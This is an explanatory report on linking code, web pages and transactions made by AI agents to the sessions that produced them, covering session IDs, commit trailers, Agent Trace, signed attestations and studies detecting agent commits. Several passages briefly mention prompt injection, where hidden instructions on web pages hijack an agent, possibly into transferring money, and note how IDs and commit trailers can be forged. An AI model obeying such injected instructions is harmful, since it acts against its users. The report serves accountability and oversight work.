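# Linking Code, Websites and Transactions Made by AI Agents to the Sessions That Created Them

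## What a link from an artifact to a session consists of

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. It can write and run code, publish web pages, post messages and pay for things. Anything these actions leave behind is an artifact. A session is one continuous run of an agent, or one conversation with it, including the prompts, outputs and calls to outside tools. Most artifacts carry no reliable sign of the session that produced them. Attribution means establishing which session, account or organisation an artifact came from. People usually want it after something has gone wrong, to stop ongoing harm or determine who is responsible.

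Suppose a bank's fraud team finds a web page that imitates the bank's login form and forwards what customers type. The team suspects an agent built the page and wants to know in which session.

### From the page to a person

Investigators have to trace the artifact to a session, the session to an account, and the account to a person, and different parties hold the records for these steps. The fraud team has only the page. The company that serves the page knows which customer uploaded it, when, and from which network (IP) address. The provider, which hosts the model and records each call to it, usually has the session log. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop, may also keep a log, and it can run on the suspect's own laptop. The provider knows which account paid for the calls, but that account often belongs to an operator, a business that deploys the agent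 for its own customers. In that case, only the operator can tell those customers apart. Finding the person's name may also require a court order to a payment company or an internet provider.

Each step can fail even when the others are correct. If someone copied the page from a harmless demonstration that an agent built for a security course, a perfect match leads to a session whose user did nothing wrong. The most common problem between session and account is shared or stolen credentials. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an API key, a secret string that lets software use an online service, does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it. *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for identifying agents (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on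 shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own. The step from account to person can fail because an agent that works on a laptop under its user's login can impersonate that user. NIST counts this as a loss of non-repudiation, the ability to hold people to actions they would like to deny.

If each of the three steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Even a correct chain does not establish who is to blame, because an instruction hidden on a website may have hijacked the agent without its user's knowledge, an attack known as prompt injection.

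The whole chain isn't always needed, however. The hosting company can remove the page with only its address. To stop the same agent from putting up another page, the provider has to find and suspend the account. Only a prosecutor or a claimant needs to identify the person.

### Inside, beside and behind the artifact

A link can be stored in the page itself. The harness could write a session identifier, a string that names one session in the records of whoever ran it, into a comment in the page's code. Programmers use a similar device called a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the message that accompanies a code change. Another such mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in generated output that a matching detector can find. Marks like these stay with the page when someone copies it whole, and the fraud team can read a plain identifier without asking anybody's permission. But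 they are easy to lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can strip metadata from content and may be able to remove watermarks. Comments can also be lost unintentionally, because many tools that compress web pages before publication routinely delete them.

A link can also be a signed record, stored separately from the page, of which session produced a file and when. Such a record can hold much more information than a mark can, and it doesn't change the page. But the fraud team has to know where to find the record, and a phisher has no reason to publish one.

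The provider and the hosting company keep logs for their own purposes. These logs exist whether or not the page carries a mark, and copying or editing the page cannot damage them. The fraud team cannot read the logs itself, so it has to persuade the provider to search them. The search can work only if the provider has not yet deleted the logs and the page contains something distinctive enough to search for. Investigators sometimes supply the distinctive part themselves with a canary, which is content they place where an agent will read it so that it later appears in the provider's logs.

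These places can be used together. For example, a page can contain a short random identifier that is meaningless to strangers but that anyone authorized to read the log can use to find the matching entry.

### Digests and signatures

A record kept separately from the page must identify the file it concerns and who made the record. A digest identifies the file. It is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from the file's bytes; SHA-256, a widely used formula, gives 256 bits for a file of any size. The same file always yields the same digest, and changing a single comma yields a completely different one. As far as anyone knows, constructing a second file to fit a given digest is impractical. The fraud team can therefore compute the digest of the phishing page and compare it with the one in the record. If the digests match, the two files are identical, but a mismatch does not rule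 out that the page came from the recorded file, since the hosting company may have inserted a visitor counter or the phisher may have changed a colour.

A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a statement *m*, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, digest of *m*)

and publishes *s* along with *m*. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if the private key produced *s* for exactly that *m*. If *m* reads "session 4711 produced the file with digest *h*", nobody can change the session number, or substitute another file, without making the check fail. A signed, machine-readable statement of this sort about one artifact is an attestation; signed provenance is the general name for signed statements of where something came from.

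A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the statement is true. An operator could sign "session 4711" when session 4712 built the page, by mistake or to shift the blame, and Verify would accept it. Verify would also accept a statement signed by a thief who had stolen the key. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats verifiability and accuracy as separate matters. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial precedent in which the company TrustARC certified the privacy policies of websites, often without carrying out the checks it claimed to make. There is evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

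Digests can also reveal changes to a log. If each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, changing an old entry means its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system, AuditableLLM, that records updates to a model this way. The log's owner could still rewrite everything from the altered entry onwards, so the method detects tampering by the owner only if an outsider has kept a later digest for comparison.

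### IDs for running systems

The fraud team's first difficulty is that the session it is looking for has no name that outsiders can use. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly a chat session with one user and one history of interaction. The ID contains an identifier, a unique string with one part for the system and one for the instance. It also contains or links to attributes, which can be any information about the instance that others might need. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They don't list the user's name, and they think a user identifier may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, for instance when a company's AI system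 controls critical infrastructure.

The proposed uses of IDs include shutting down a malfunctioning agent and checking whether an agent has a safety certificate, but the closest to the phishing page is a hypothetical case of scam calls. A user starts an agent, which creates sub-agents at several providers, and each sub-agent telephones victims. The telephone company requires an ID before it connects a call and stores the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the providers, obtain a warrant for the logs if they need one, and follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that police could trace IP addresses instead, so the ID might only save time. For the phishing page, the hosting company would ask for an ID at upload. In both cases, a criminal can avoid the scheme by running an agent at home or choosing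 a provider that issues no IDs. The proposed remedy is for the service to refuse or slow down agents that have no ID.

Existing identifiers do not link an artifact to the session that created it. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but if a user ran forty sessions on the day of the upload, any of them could be the source. Access tokens are specific to one service, including those used by OAuth (a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to a service). The token that the hosting company received cannot connect the agent to what it did at the company that sold the web address, or connect a sub-agent to its parent. IP addresses change, and several people can share one. An agent could state its name in each request, but any attacker could send the same name.

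IDs can also be forged, and Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing it. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and pretend that a trusted company issued it, or take a genuine ID and use it for a different instance. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against invention. Reuse is harder to prevent, because the signature on a stolen ID remains valid. If the phisher pastes the ID of a stranger's session into the page, the fraud team will detect the trick only if the signed statement also covers the page, for example by including its digest. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against people without the means to defend themselves, and that an ID should probably never be the only evidence.

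In 2025 Chan and colleagues described agent IDs as one part of what they call agent infrastructure. Two other parts are certification, meaning checkable claims about how an agent behaves or what it can access, and identity binding, which verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. Identity binding covers the last step, where the fraud team would need a person or company to hold responsible. It does not require publishing anyone's name, because a trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers share customer details in a criminal investigation.

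The same authors point out that IDs can expose the agents and people they identify. If a log of activity under an ID leaks, attackers can use it to pick out valuable targets. They can then plant prompt injections in the services an agent visits and perhaps make it transfer money. The 2024 paper had already warned that outsiders could track an ID from site to site, as advertisers do with cookies, and that criminals or governments could gain access to the database that connects IDs to accounts. Changing the ID every session limits this tracking, but the links between parent and descendant IDs, which the police would need, make some of it possible again.

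### The standards of 2026

The idea has since become widely accepted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles and expects identifiers to help verify a counterparty, attribute an action afterwards and intervene when an agent causes harm. The standards are less settled. Otsuka and colleagues graded the main candidates in April 2026, including several from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

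| Standard | What it provides | Verdict | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Short-lived cryptographic identity for a running process | Available | Covers identity, not permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access that a user grants to a program | Partial | No chains of several delegations |
| SAML | Login across organisations through a browser | Fails | Assumes a human at the browser |
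| Model Context Protocol | Connection between agents and tools | Partial | Leaves identity out by design |
| Agent2Agent | Discovery and messages between agents | Partial | Gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
| AIMS (IETF draft) | Existing standards combined for agents | Partial | Security sections unfinished |

The AIMS draft was one group's private submission when the survey appeared, but by September the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted the text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that companies selling agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats.

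Otsuka and colleagues find five gaps that none of the standards closes. No credential can show whether an agent is pursuing its user's intention or a hijacker's. When one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised the final action. Copies of an agent can all present the same credential. Organisations cannot see much of what their agents do, and strict rules push some agents into unmonitored channels. Nobody has established what resources this checking would require across large fleets of agents.

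Two of their observations apply to the phishing page. The first is that current mechanisms authenticate a process but not what happens inside it. SPIFFE can prove that a known process uploaded the page, but not which prompt led to it or whether the process was still following its user's instructions. The second is that no standard ensures that the logs of different organisations are consistent or even compatible, so the provider, the operator and the hosting company may each hold an accurate record that nobody can match to the other two. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026), a draft from May 2026, is meant to make it possible to reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action. In the same month, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a meeting on tracing agents across services. The IETF declined the request in July,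 but its later meeting in San Francisco included a session on the subject, which *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes.

The larger limitation is that these standards serve parties who want to identify themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a demonstration project on agents inside enterprises. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a phisher's agent.

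### Five questions for any link

Whatever form a link takes, the fraud team would want to know five things about it.

- Is it accurate? The link should lead to the right session and the right account. A test's false-positive rate is the share of unrelated items that it wrongly reports as matches, and a tiny rate can still do damage at a provider's scale: at one in a hundred thousand, a search through ten million unrelated sessions returns about a hundred of them.
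- Does it help with takedown, that is, with removing the page or suspending the account behind it? A link that takes three months to resolve may convict the phisher, but it will not protect the customers who are typing in their passwords today.
- Who can forge it? The answer may be anyone with a text editor, only the holder of a signing key, or only an employee with access to the logs.
- Does it survive export? Copying, editing, converting or republishing a page can all cause stripping, the loss of an identifying mark, whether or not anyone intends it.
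- What does it reveal, and to whom? The session behind an artifact often contains far more than the artifact does. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose visits to airline websites disclose little, while the instructions to the agent disclose a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer does not know about.

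## Session links in code repositories: GitHub Copilot and Agent Trace

Code repositories already record who changed each line and when, so they are a convenient place to store links to sessions. Two designs for such links appeared in early 2026. GitHub, the largest host of public code, began adding the address of the session log to each commit its cloud agent makes. Cursor, which sells a code editor built around AI agents, proposed a format that any tool could use to record which session produced which lines.

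### What a Git commit holds

Most developers use a program called Git to keep the history of their code. Each step in that history is a commit, which holds a snapshot of the project's files, the digest of the commit before it, the names and email addresses of an author and a committer (whoever put the commit in place), their timestamps, and a message explaining the change. Git computes a digest of all this and uses its 40 hexadecimal characters as the commit's identifier. The message can end with commit trailers, such as the common `Co-authored-by`, which names another author, whom GitHub displays beside the first. Git does not check any of these names, and it takes the author's name from a settings file that anyone can edit on their own machine.

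Developers usually make a series of commits on a branch, a separate line of the history, and then ask the project to accept them through a pull request. Many projects then squash the branch, replacing its commits with one new commit that contains the combined change.

### GitHub's link from commit to session

GitHub's agent, Copilot, can work in a developer's editor or in the cloud. The cloud agent, which GitHub earlier called the coding agent, takes a task, works on it in the background on a temporary machine and delivers the result as commits. Its commits have linked to their sessions since March 2026, when GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* introduced a new trailer. Copilot is the author of such a commit, and the message ends roughly like this:

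```
Fix date parsing for two-digit years

Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log>
Co-authored-by: <the person who gave Copilot the task>
```

The link therefore covers two of the three steps in the chain, from artifact to session and from session to account. GitHub runs the agent, keeps the log and hosts the repository, so nobody has to match records from separate companies. The co-author line can still mislead, because GitHub lets a second user prompt Copilot within somebody else's session. A reader has to open the log to find out whether the person who started the task also asked for a particular change.

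According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can see the cloud agent's sessions by default. As worded, this would include every visitor to a public repository. The log contains the prompts, the responses, the changes to files, the tools that Copilot used and its internal reasoning. Maintainers who find a backdoor in a commit can therefore check within minutes whether the user asked for it or the agent got the idea from a web page. However, the log also exposes whatever the user typed or pasted into the session, including private material.

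GitHub calls the link permanent, but its guide gives no retention period for the log that the link opens. Users can archive a cloud session, which removes it from their list, but they cannot delete it.

Sessions on a developer's own machine, by contrast, are private unless the user shares them, and VS Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* explains how users can delete them from both the machine and GitHub. An employer can keep its own copy. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) says that since July 2026, enterprise customers with company-managed accounts can send the prompts, responses and tool calls from all versions of Copilot to a store of their choice. They can also request the previous 48 hours of data from GitHub, so a company that had not set up the stream could not use this route if it noticed an incident more than 48 hours after it happened.

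### What other coding agents write by default

Most other agents record the tool's name in a commit but not the session. A co-author line shows that Claude Code or Cursor took part, but a developer may run dozens of sessions with either tool in a week.

Anthropic comes closest to GitHub's design. Its coding agent, Claude Code, adds a `Co-Authored-By` trailer with the model's name. If the user runs it from the web or through Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, it also adds a `Claude-Session` trailer with a link to the session. An ordinary terminal session gets no link, and by default Claude Code deletes session files from the user's machine after 30 days. Users can switch off both trailers in a settings file, but an employer can prevent this by distributing settings that override theirs.

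Cursor's staff explain in a support thread, *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, that users can turn off the local agent's "Made with Cursor" trailer, but its cloud agents always commit as Cursor Agent and add the user as co-author. In April 2026, staff confirmed in *Autonomous Commit Attribution* that no setting yet removed the cloud agents' mark. *Attribution settings not working* mentions a bug that leaves the local agent's trailer in place even when it is turned off, if Cursor runs inside certain other editors.

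OpenAI's *Config basics* lists the commit trailer of its agent Codex as an experimental feature that is off by default. A user who turns it on can still replace the trailer's text or leave it blank, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

| Agent | Default mark in a commit | Link to the session | Can the user remove the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot as author, user as co-author, signature | Yes | No setting in GitHub's guide |
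| Copilot in VS Code | Co-author line, on or off depending on the release | None documented | Yes |
| Claude Code | Co-author line with the model's name | Web and Remote Control sessions only | Yes |
| Cursor, local agent | "Made with Cursor" trailer | None documented | Yes, apart from the bug |
| Cursor, cloud agent | Cursor Agent as author, user as co-author | None documented | No, as of April 2026 |
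| Codex, local agent | None | None documented | Off unless the user enables it |

The defaults also change. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's co-author line in three consecutive releases of its editor VS Code. One of these changes mislabeled commits on a large scale. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that an update on April 16 switched the line from off to on for all commits, and VS Code then credited Copilot even on commits by people who had disabled its AI features.

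### Agent Trace

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which can combine work from several sessions and people. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (January 2026), a draft specification, tracks contributions by line and stores this information outside the commit message. Its basic unit is the trace record, which must have a version number, a unique identifier, a timestamp and a list of files. Each file has a path and a list of the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation has one or more line ranges.

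The remaining fields are optional. A conversation can include a web link, a contributor type (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and a model identifier. If two agents shared the work, a range can specify a different contributor from the rest of the conversation. A range can also include a content hash, a short fingerprint of its text used to find the lines after they have moved. The record can specify the commit and the tool, and vendors can add their own data, such as a confidence score.

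To get from a line of code to a session, a reader runs Git's `blame` command, which shows the commit that last changed each line. The reader then looks up the trace record for that commit and file, finds the range that includes the line, and follows the conversation's link.

This works only if the tool filled in the optional fields. The shortest valid example in the specification records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time, with no commit, model or conversation. A tool can therefore comply with Agent Trace without linking to a session. Even when there is a link, the specification doesn't require the company hosting the conversation to keep it or let anyone read it.

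Cursor deliberately left open where the records are stored, so they can go into local files, a database or Git notes (remarks that Git attaches to a commit without changing it). It also left open what should happen to a record when developers merge or rewrite commits, and expects different tools to try different solutions. If an agent writes a script that writes code, tools should still attribute that code to the agent, but the developers of each tool have to work out how. Agent Trace explicitly does not aim to cover legal ownership of the code, the training data behind it, its quality, or any particular user interface.

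Adoption of Agent Trace has been modest. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw "early signals" of adoption, citing support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI, and advised teams to assess the tools. In June an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod tried the format in *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026). The specification was still at version 0.1.0, there was no standard tool for reading the records, and Git had no built-in support for the format. The engineer wrote a recorder and adapted a viewer to trace a line of code to its session.

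### One function, three edits

Suppose an agent writes a 20-line function that parses dates, and the developer commits it. Call this commit A. In simplified form, a full trace record would contain the following:

```
file:          src/dates.py
lines:         41-60
content hash:  5c07d2ee
contributor:   AI, with the model's identifier
conversation:  <address of session 4711>
revision:      commit A
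```

Tools usually write this record when the agent edits the file, before commit A exists. Classmethod's engineer points out that Cursor's sample code reads the current commit from Git at that moment, so it records the commit before the edit. A reader who looks for records under commit A would then find nothing. This example assumes that the tool fills in the right commit afterwards.

The developer then moves the function to another file (commit B) and rewrites six of its lines (commit C). When the project's maintainers accept the branch, they squash all three commits and some unrelated work into commit D.

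| Stage | Result of an ordinary `blame` | Lookup by commit and line | Lookup by content hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function committed | A for all 20 lines | Finds session 4711 | Finds session 4711 |
| Moved to another file | B for all 20 lines | Fails | Finds session 4711 |
| Six lines rewritten | B for 14 lines, C for 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Squashed | D for all 20 lines | Fails | Fails |

Some of these losses are avoidable. Git has a slower form of `blame` that looks for lines copied from other files. After the move, it would trace all 20 lines back to commit A. After the rewrite, it would trace most of the 14 untouched lines, provided the surviving pieces are long enough to recognise. The content hash fails after the rewrite because it covers the whole range, so changing even one line changes the hash. A tool could record a hash for each line instead, but short lines such as a closing bracket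 are so common that they would match other people's code. The content hash may also be missing, since Cursor's sample code does not write one.

Squashing does the most damage. It leaves commit A out of the project's main history, so the record refers to a commit that a fresh copy of the repository may not contain. A trailer can survive if whoever squashes the branch keeps the old commit messages in the new one. The `Agent-Logs-Url` line then still leads to a session, but no longer identifies particular lines of code. If they write a new message instead, the trailer is lost. GitHub's page for the pull request may still list the original commits, but the reader has to know to look there.

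After all this, the record still contains a time, an old path and the address of session 4711. Someone who suspected that session could open its log, compare it with the finished function and find 14 identical lines. But they could not find the record from the function alone.

Classmethod's engineer avoided part of the problem by using Jujutsu, a newer alternative to Git that gives each change an identifier that stays the same when developers edit or reorder their history. In one test, the agent wrote lines 1 to 6 of a file and a person added a function at lines 8 to 11. The viewer correctly marked the agent's lines as AI-written. If the person had inserted text among those lines, the recorded range would have been wrong. Squashing one change into another still broke the link.

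The test also revealed two less obvious weaknesses. The engineer kept the file of trace records out of version control to avoid cluttering the history, so anyone who copied the repository would get the code without the records. Claude Code also did not pass the model's name to the recording script, so the first version of the script wrote in a fixed name. If the user had switched models, each record would have unintentionally named the wrong model.

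### False trailers and signed commits

Git makes it hard to change an old link unnoticed. A commit's identifier is a digest that covers its message, so changing one character of an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer changes the identifier. As in any chained log, the identifiers of all later commits change too, and anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can detect this.

None of this stops someone from writing a false trailer. A developer can set the author's name to Copilot, name a colleague as co-author and paste in the address of a real session, and Git will still compute a valid digest of the commit. A reader can't detect the forgery from the trailer alone, but can open the session log, which GitHub controls, and check whether it shows the agent making that exact change.

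Trace records are easier to tamper with. They have no signature field, and if they sit in an ordinary file outside version control, anyone who can edit the file can change them undetected. The content hash adds little protection. The specification's example uses MurmurHash3, a hash function designed for fast lookup, and its result is only 32 bits long. A forger can quickly construct a different text with the same hash, unlike with SHA-256.

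A signed commit contains a digital signature over everything else in it, including the files, the author, the message and any trailers. Copilot could not sign commits until April 2026. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explained that GitHub disabled the agent in repositories that required signatures unless an administrator exempted it. The cloud agent now signs every commit, and GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the resulting "Verified" label as assurance that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

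The signature makes it much harder to pass off a commit as Copilot's, because the forger would need GitHub's key. It also protects the link to the session, because the trailer is part of what GitHub signed. But developers can also sign commits, including ones with an invented `Agent-Logs-Url` line, so readers need to check whose signature it is. Squashing the agent's commits discards their signatures, and the new commit needs its own. An agent on a user's laptop may be able to sign with the user's key. A signed attestation can cover more than a commit does, such as the prompts and tests behind a change.

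### From the repository to the finished program

These marks belong to the history of the source code, which users of a program normally never receive. A compiler translates the source files into machine instructions. It discards the comments and ignores the commit messages, which Git keeps in a separate hidden folder. Websites also lose the information, because build tools combine many source files into a few compressed ones and the developer uploads only those. Nothing in the uploaded files corresponds to "lines 41 to 60 of src/dates.py".

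One exception is the standard build tool for the programming language Go, which since 2022 has put the commit identifier into the programs it produces, unless the developer turns this off. Someone who finds such a program can read the identifier and, if they can open the repository, follow it to the trailer and the session log. This is unlikely to help with malware or a phishing page, because the repository, if there is one, will probably be private, and an agent can write a web page straight to a server without making a commit.

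### How many agent commits carry a mark

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of a coding agent in mid-October 2025, such as configuration files, branch names and commit messages. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues note in *Agentic Much?* (2026) that users can disable all of the traces their study looked for.

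*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports the largest count, from a search of a collection of more than 180 million repositories. An October 2025 snapshot contained 850,157 commits with a mark from Claude Code. Only 28,154 of these (3.3%) listed Claude's own account as the author, so a search by account alone would have missed nearly all of them. In projects with at least one marked commit, marked commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots.

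Commit history reveals little of Codex's work. An earlier dataset, AIDev, contained 814,522 pull requests by Codex from 84,704 repositories, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its mark, and the commit history identified Codex in only 37 of those repositories. They attribute the gap to squashing, which removes the agent's name when a project accepts the pull request. Codex also adds no trailer by default, which may well account for some of the gap.

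When the two researchers checked samples of the marks by hand, all the matches on an agent's account were correct, as were 75 to 90% of the matches on text in the message. Searching for names is more error-prone because some programmers are named Claude.

It is harder to measure how much agent-written code has no mark, because an unmarked commit looks like anybody else's. Khosravani and Mockus found that 36.4% of the 21,078 projects with a configuration file for Claude had no commit with Claude's mark in the same snapshot. This figure doesn't measure how often people conceal their use of the agent. Some projects may have set it up and never used it, while others may have turned attribution off or let the agent edit files that a person then committed. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, also warns that marks capture only part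 of AI-assisted work.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agent commits without the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects. About 6% of those made between June 2025 and August 2026 had a recognised agent mark, mostly from Claude Code. The researchers removed the marks and trained detectors on what was left. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector scored the agent's higher 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the test commits were by agents. At its working threshold, the detector caught half of these, but two thirds of the commits it flagged were by people, so it would wrongly flag about 5,900 of every 100,000 commits.

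The detectors relied mostly on agents' tendency to write long commit messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, their main detector did little better than chance at identifying Claude Code's commits. A user can evade it by asking the agent for shorter messages. The detector also depended on training data from the agent it was meant to detect. A version trained only on other agents caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold.

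Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) seems to contradict this, with a score of 97.2% (on a measure that combines precision and recall) for telling five agents apart by the style of their pull requests, but its task was easier. Every pull request came from one of the five agents, so the classifier did not have to find a few agent pull requests among many human ones, and a pull request offers more text to judge than a single commit does. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the tool, not which of a million Claude Code sessions produced a commit.

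Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects that need to know whether an agent contributed to a change require disclosure, for instance by automatically checking for a commit trailer before accepting the change. They also want the makers of agents to record attribution in a form that survives squashing, such as signed metadata. They illustrate the problem with a dispute over an open-source media player. A contributor submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent mark on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and there was no way to tell from the repository who was right.

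## Signed records of agent work: Agentic Process Evidence

Many software companies sign a record of how they built each program, so customers can check that nobody has swapped or altered it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, October 2026) proposes that companies also sign a record of the agent sessions behind each code change. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing programs and controlling their release, so their employer could profit from the idea. The paper describes the components but does not report using them. Its motivating examples include the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, where agents exchanged messages through a copy of JFrog's Artifactory software.

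### What existing build records contain

The proposal reuses the statement format of in-toto, an open-source framework for signed claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a subject, which identifies one or more artifacts by their digests, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. A label gives the type of claim so that software can parse it. A signature over the whole statement makes it an attestation.

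SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds. One half describes the inputs: the kind of build, its settings, and the source code and other files used. The other half identifies the particular run and the service that ran it, called the builder. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* points out that no single tool holds all this information. For example, the build service supplies the builder's identity and the source, while the store that keeps the finished program supplies its digest.

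Sigstore makes signing easier because a company doesn't have to guard one key for years. It issues a key that works only briefly and ties it to an identity the signer already has, such as an email login. A stolen key therefore soon becomes useless. Sigstore also enters each signature in a public log that accepts additions but no changes, so the key's owner can search for signatures they never made.

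None of these tools identifies an agent session, because the agent has finished before the build starts. The builder receives a commit and produces the same record whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A bill of materials, the list of components in a program, can show which programs contain a vulnerable package, but not which session added the package.

Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, came closer by adding rules for source code. From the second of its four levels upwards, the *Source* track requires the platform that hosts a repository to attest who made each change, when they made it, and which controls the platform enforced. However, the attestation identifies the person only by account, and one account can run many sessions. The rules also provide for a "trusted robot", an automated program whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent fits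 this description poorly, since a web page can redirect it without changing its code. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its attestations, so a platform could include a session identifier, but SLSA doesn't require one.

### From three sessions to a signed statement

Kainan and Hershman illustrate their design with an invented change to an online ordering service. A developer named Ada has a ticket, FIN-3678, that asks for a rate limit on new orders. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer's software can send in a given time. Ada works in the Cursor editor with the model Claude Opus 4.8 and produces the commit bf02510 over three sessions.

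A program the paper calls the runtime attaches to the harness and logs each session. It can subscribe to events the harness emits, read the harness's transcript, or run as a proxy that passes messages between the agent and its model and tools. The first log begins at 08:51:02 with Ada's prompt. It then records the agent's reasoning, its request to read the development guidelines, a tool call that lists the service's web addresses, the creation of a file named `rate_limit.py`, and the agent's reply. The session ends at 08:52:05. The format requires only a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one event with a time, so a valid log can omit the model.

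The commit has no identifier until Ada makes it at 09:10:44, so the runtime first groups the sessions under their own label. Once the commit exists, the runtime uploads the three logs to a registry, a store for software and related records, and computes the SHA-256 digest of each so that nobody can swap a log unnoticed.

At 09:11:02 the runtime signs an in-toto statement. Its subject is the commit, and its predicate links to the logs. In simplified form, it contains the following:

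```
subject:    commit bf02510
sessions:   a1b2c3d4   digest 7c3a1f8e...
            b7c1e2a0   digest 11ab44c0...
            c8d2f3b1   digest 77e0a91c...
harness:    Cursor 3.5.33
model:      Claude Opus 4.8
task:       FIN-3678
owner:      ada@myorg.com
reviewer:   ada@myorg.com
result:     COMPLETED
```

Ada is listed as both owner and reviewer, so the reviewer entry shows only that the developer looked over the agent's work. SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to a change.

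Before a project merges or releases code, the code has to pass a check called a gate. The gate fetches the statement, checks that an authorised signer signed it, confirms that its subject is the commit being merged or released, and recomputes the digest of every log. It can then apply the company's rules, such as a list of approved models. If the statement is missing or any check fails, the gate blocks the release. GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as passed, so the gate has to report a failure when it finds no statement.

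Comparing fields isn't enough to check some rules, such as a requirement that the agent follow the company's architecture guidelines. For these, Kainan and Hershman suggest having a second model read the logs and issue its own signed verdict. In the example, a checker built on Claude Sonnet 4 takes 15 seconds to find that the sessions complied with three policies. They don't measure how often such a checker would be wrong.

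### From a running program back to the session

Suppose months later the rate limiter starts refusing genuine orders, and the company wants to know what the agent was told to do. An engineer would have to work backwards from the program on the server.

The engineer first computes the program's digest and looks for a SLSA build record that lists the same digest as its subject. The program itself may not contain a pointer to this record, so the engineer needs to know which registry to search. If someone compressed, patched or repackaged the program after the build, the digests will not match.

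The build record should list the commit that the builder used, but its list of other inputs may be incomplete. The documentation of in-toto's SLSA library, *package v1*, describes the completeness of this list as "best effort", at least up to the third build level. It gives the example of a build script that downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive. Both downloads should appear in the record, but if the archive is left out, the engineer can't trace any code inside it to its source.

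The commit in the build record is also only the version of the project that the builder started from. The faulty line may be much older, so the engineer has to find bf02510 with Git's `blame` command, which has problems with moved and rewritten code.

Without Agentic Process Evidence or a session link in the commit message, the search would usually stop at the account that made the commit. The signed statement links the commit to three sessions but doesn't record which of them wrote the faulty line, so the engineer still has to search the logs. Kainan and Hershman leave line-level evidence to future work and suggest combining their format with Agent Trace.

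Squashing can break this step too, because the new commit has an identifier that does not appear in any earlier statement. The paper recommends signing only once the commit exists on the project's main branch. That works for a gate that controls deployment, but it is too late for a gate that controls merging. A team that squashes its commits and wants both gates would need a separate statement for each.

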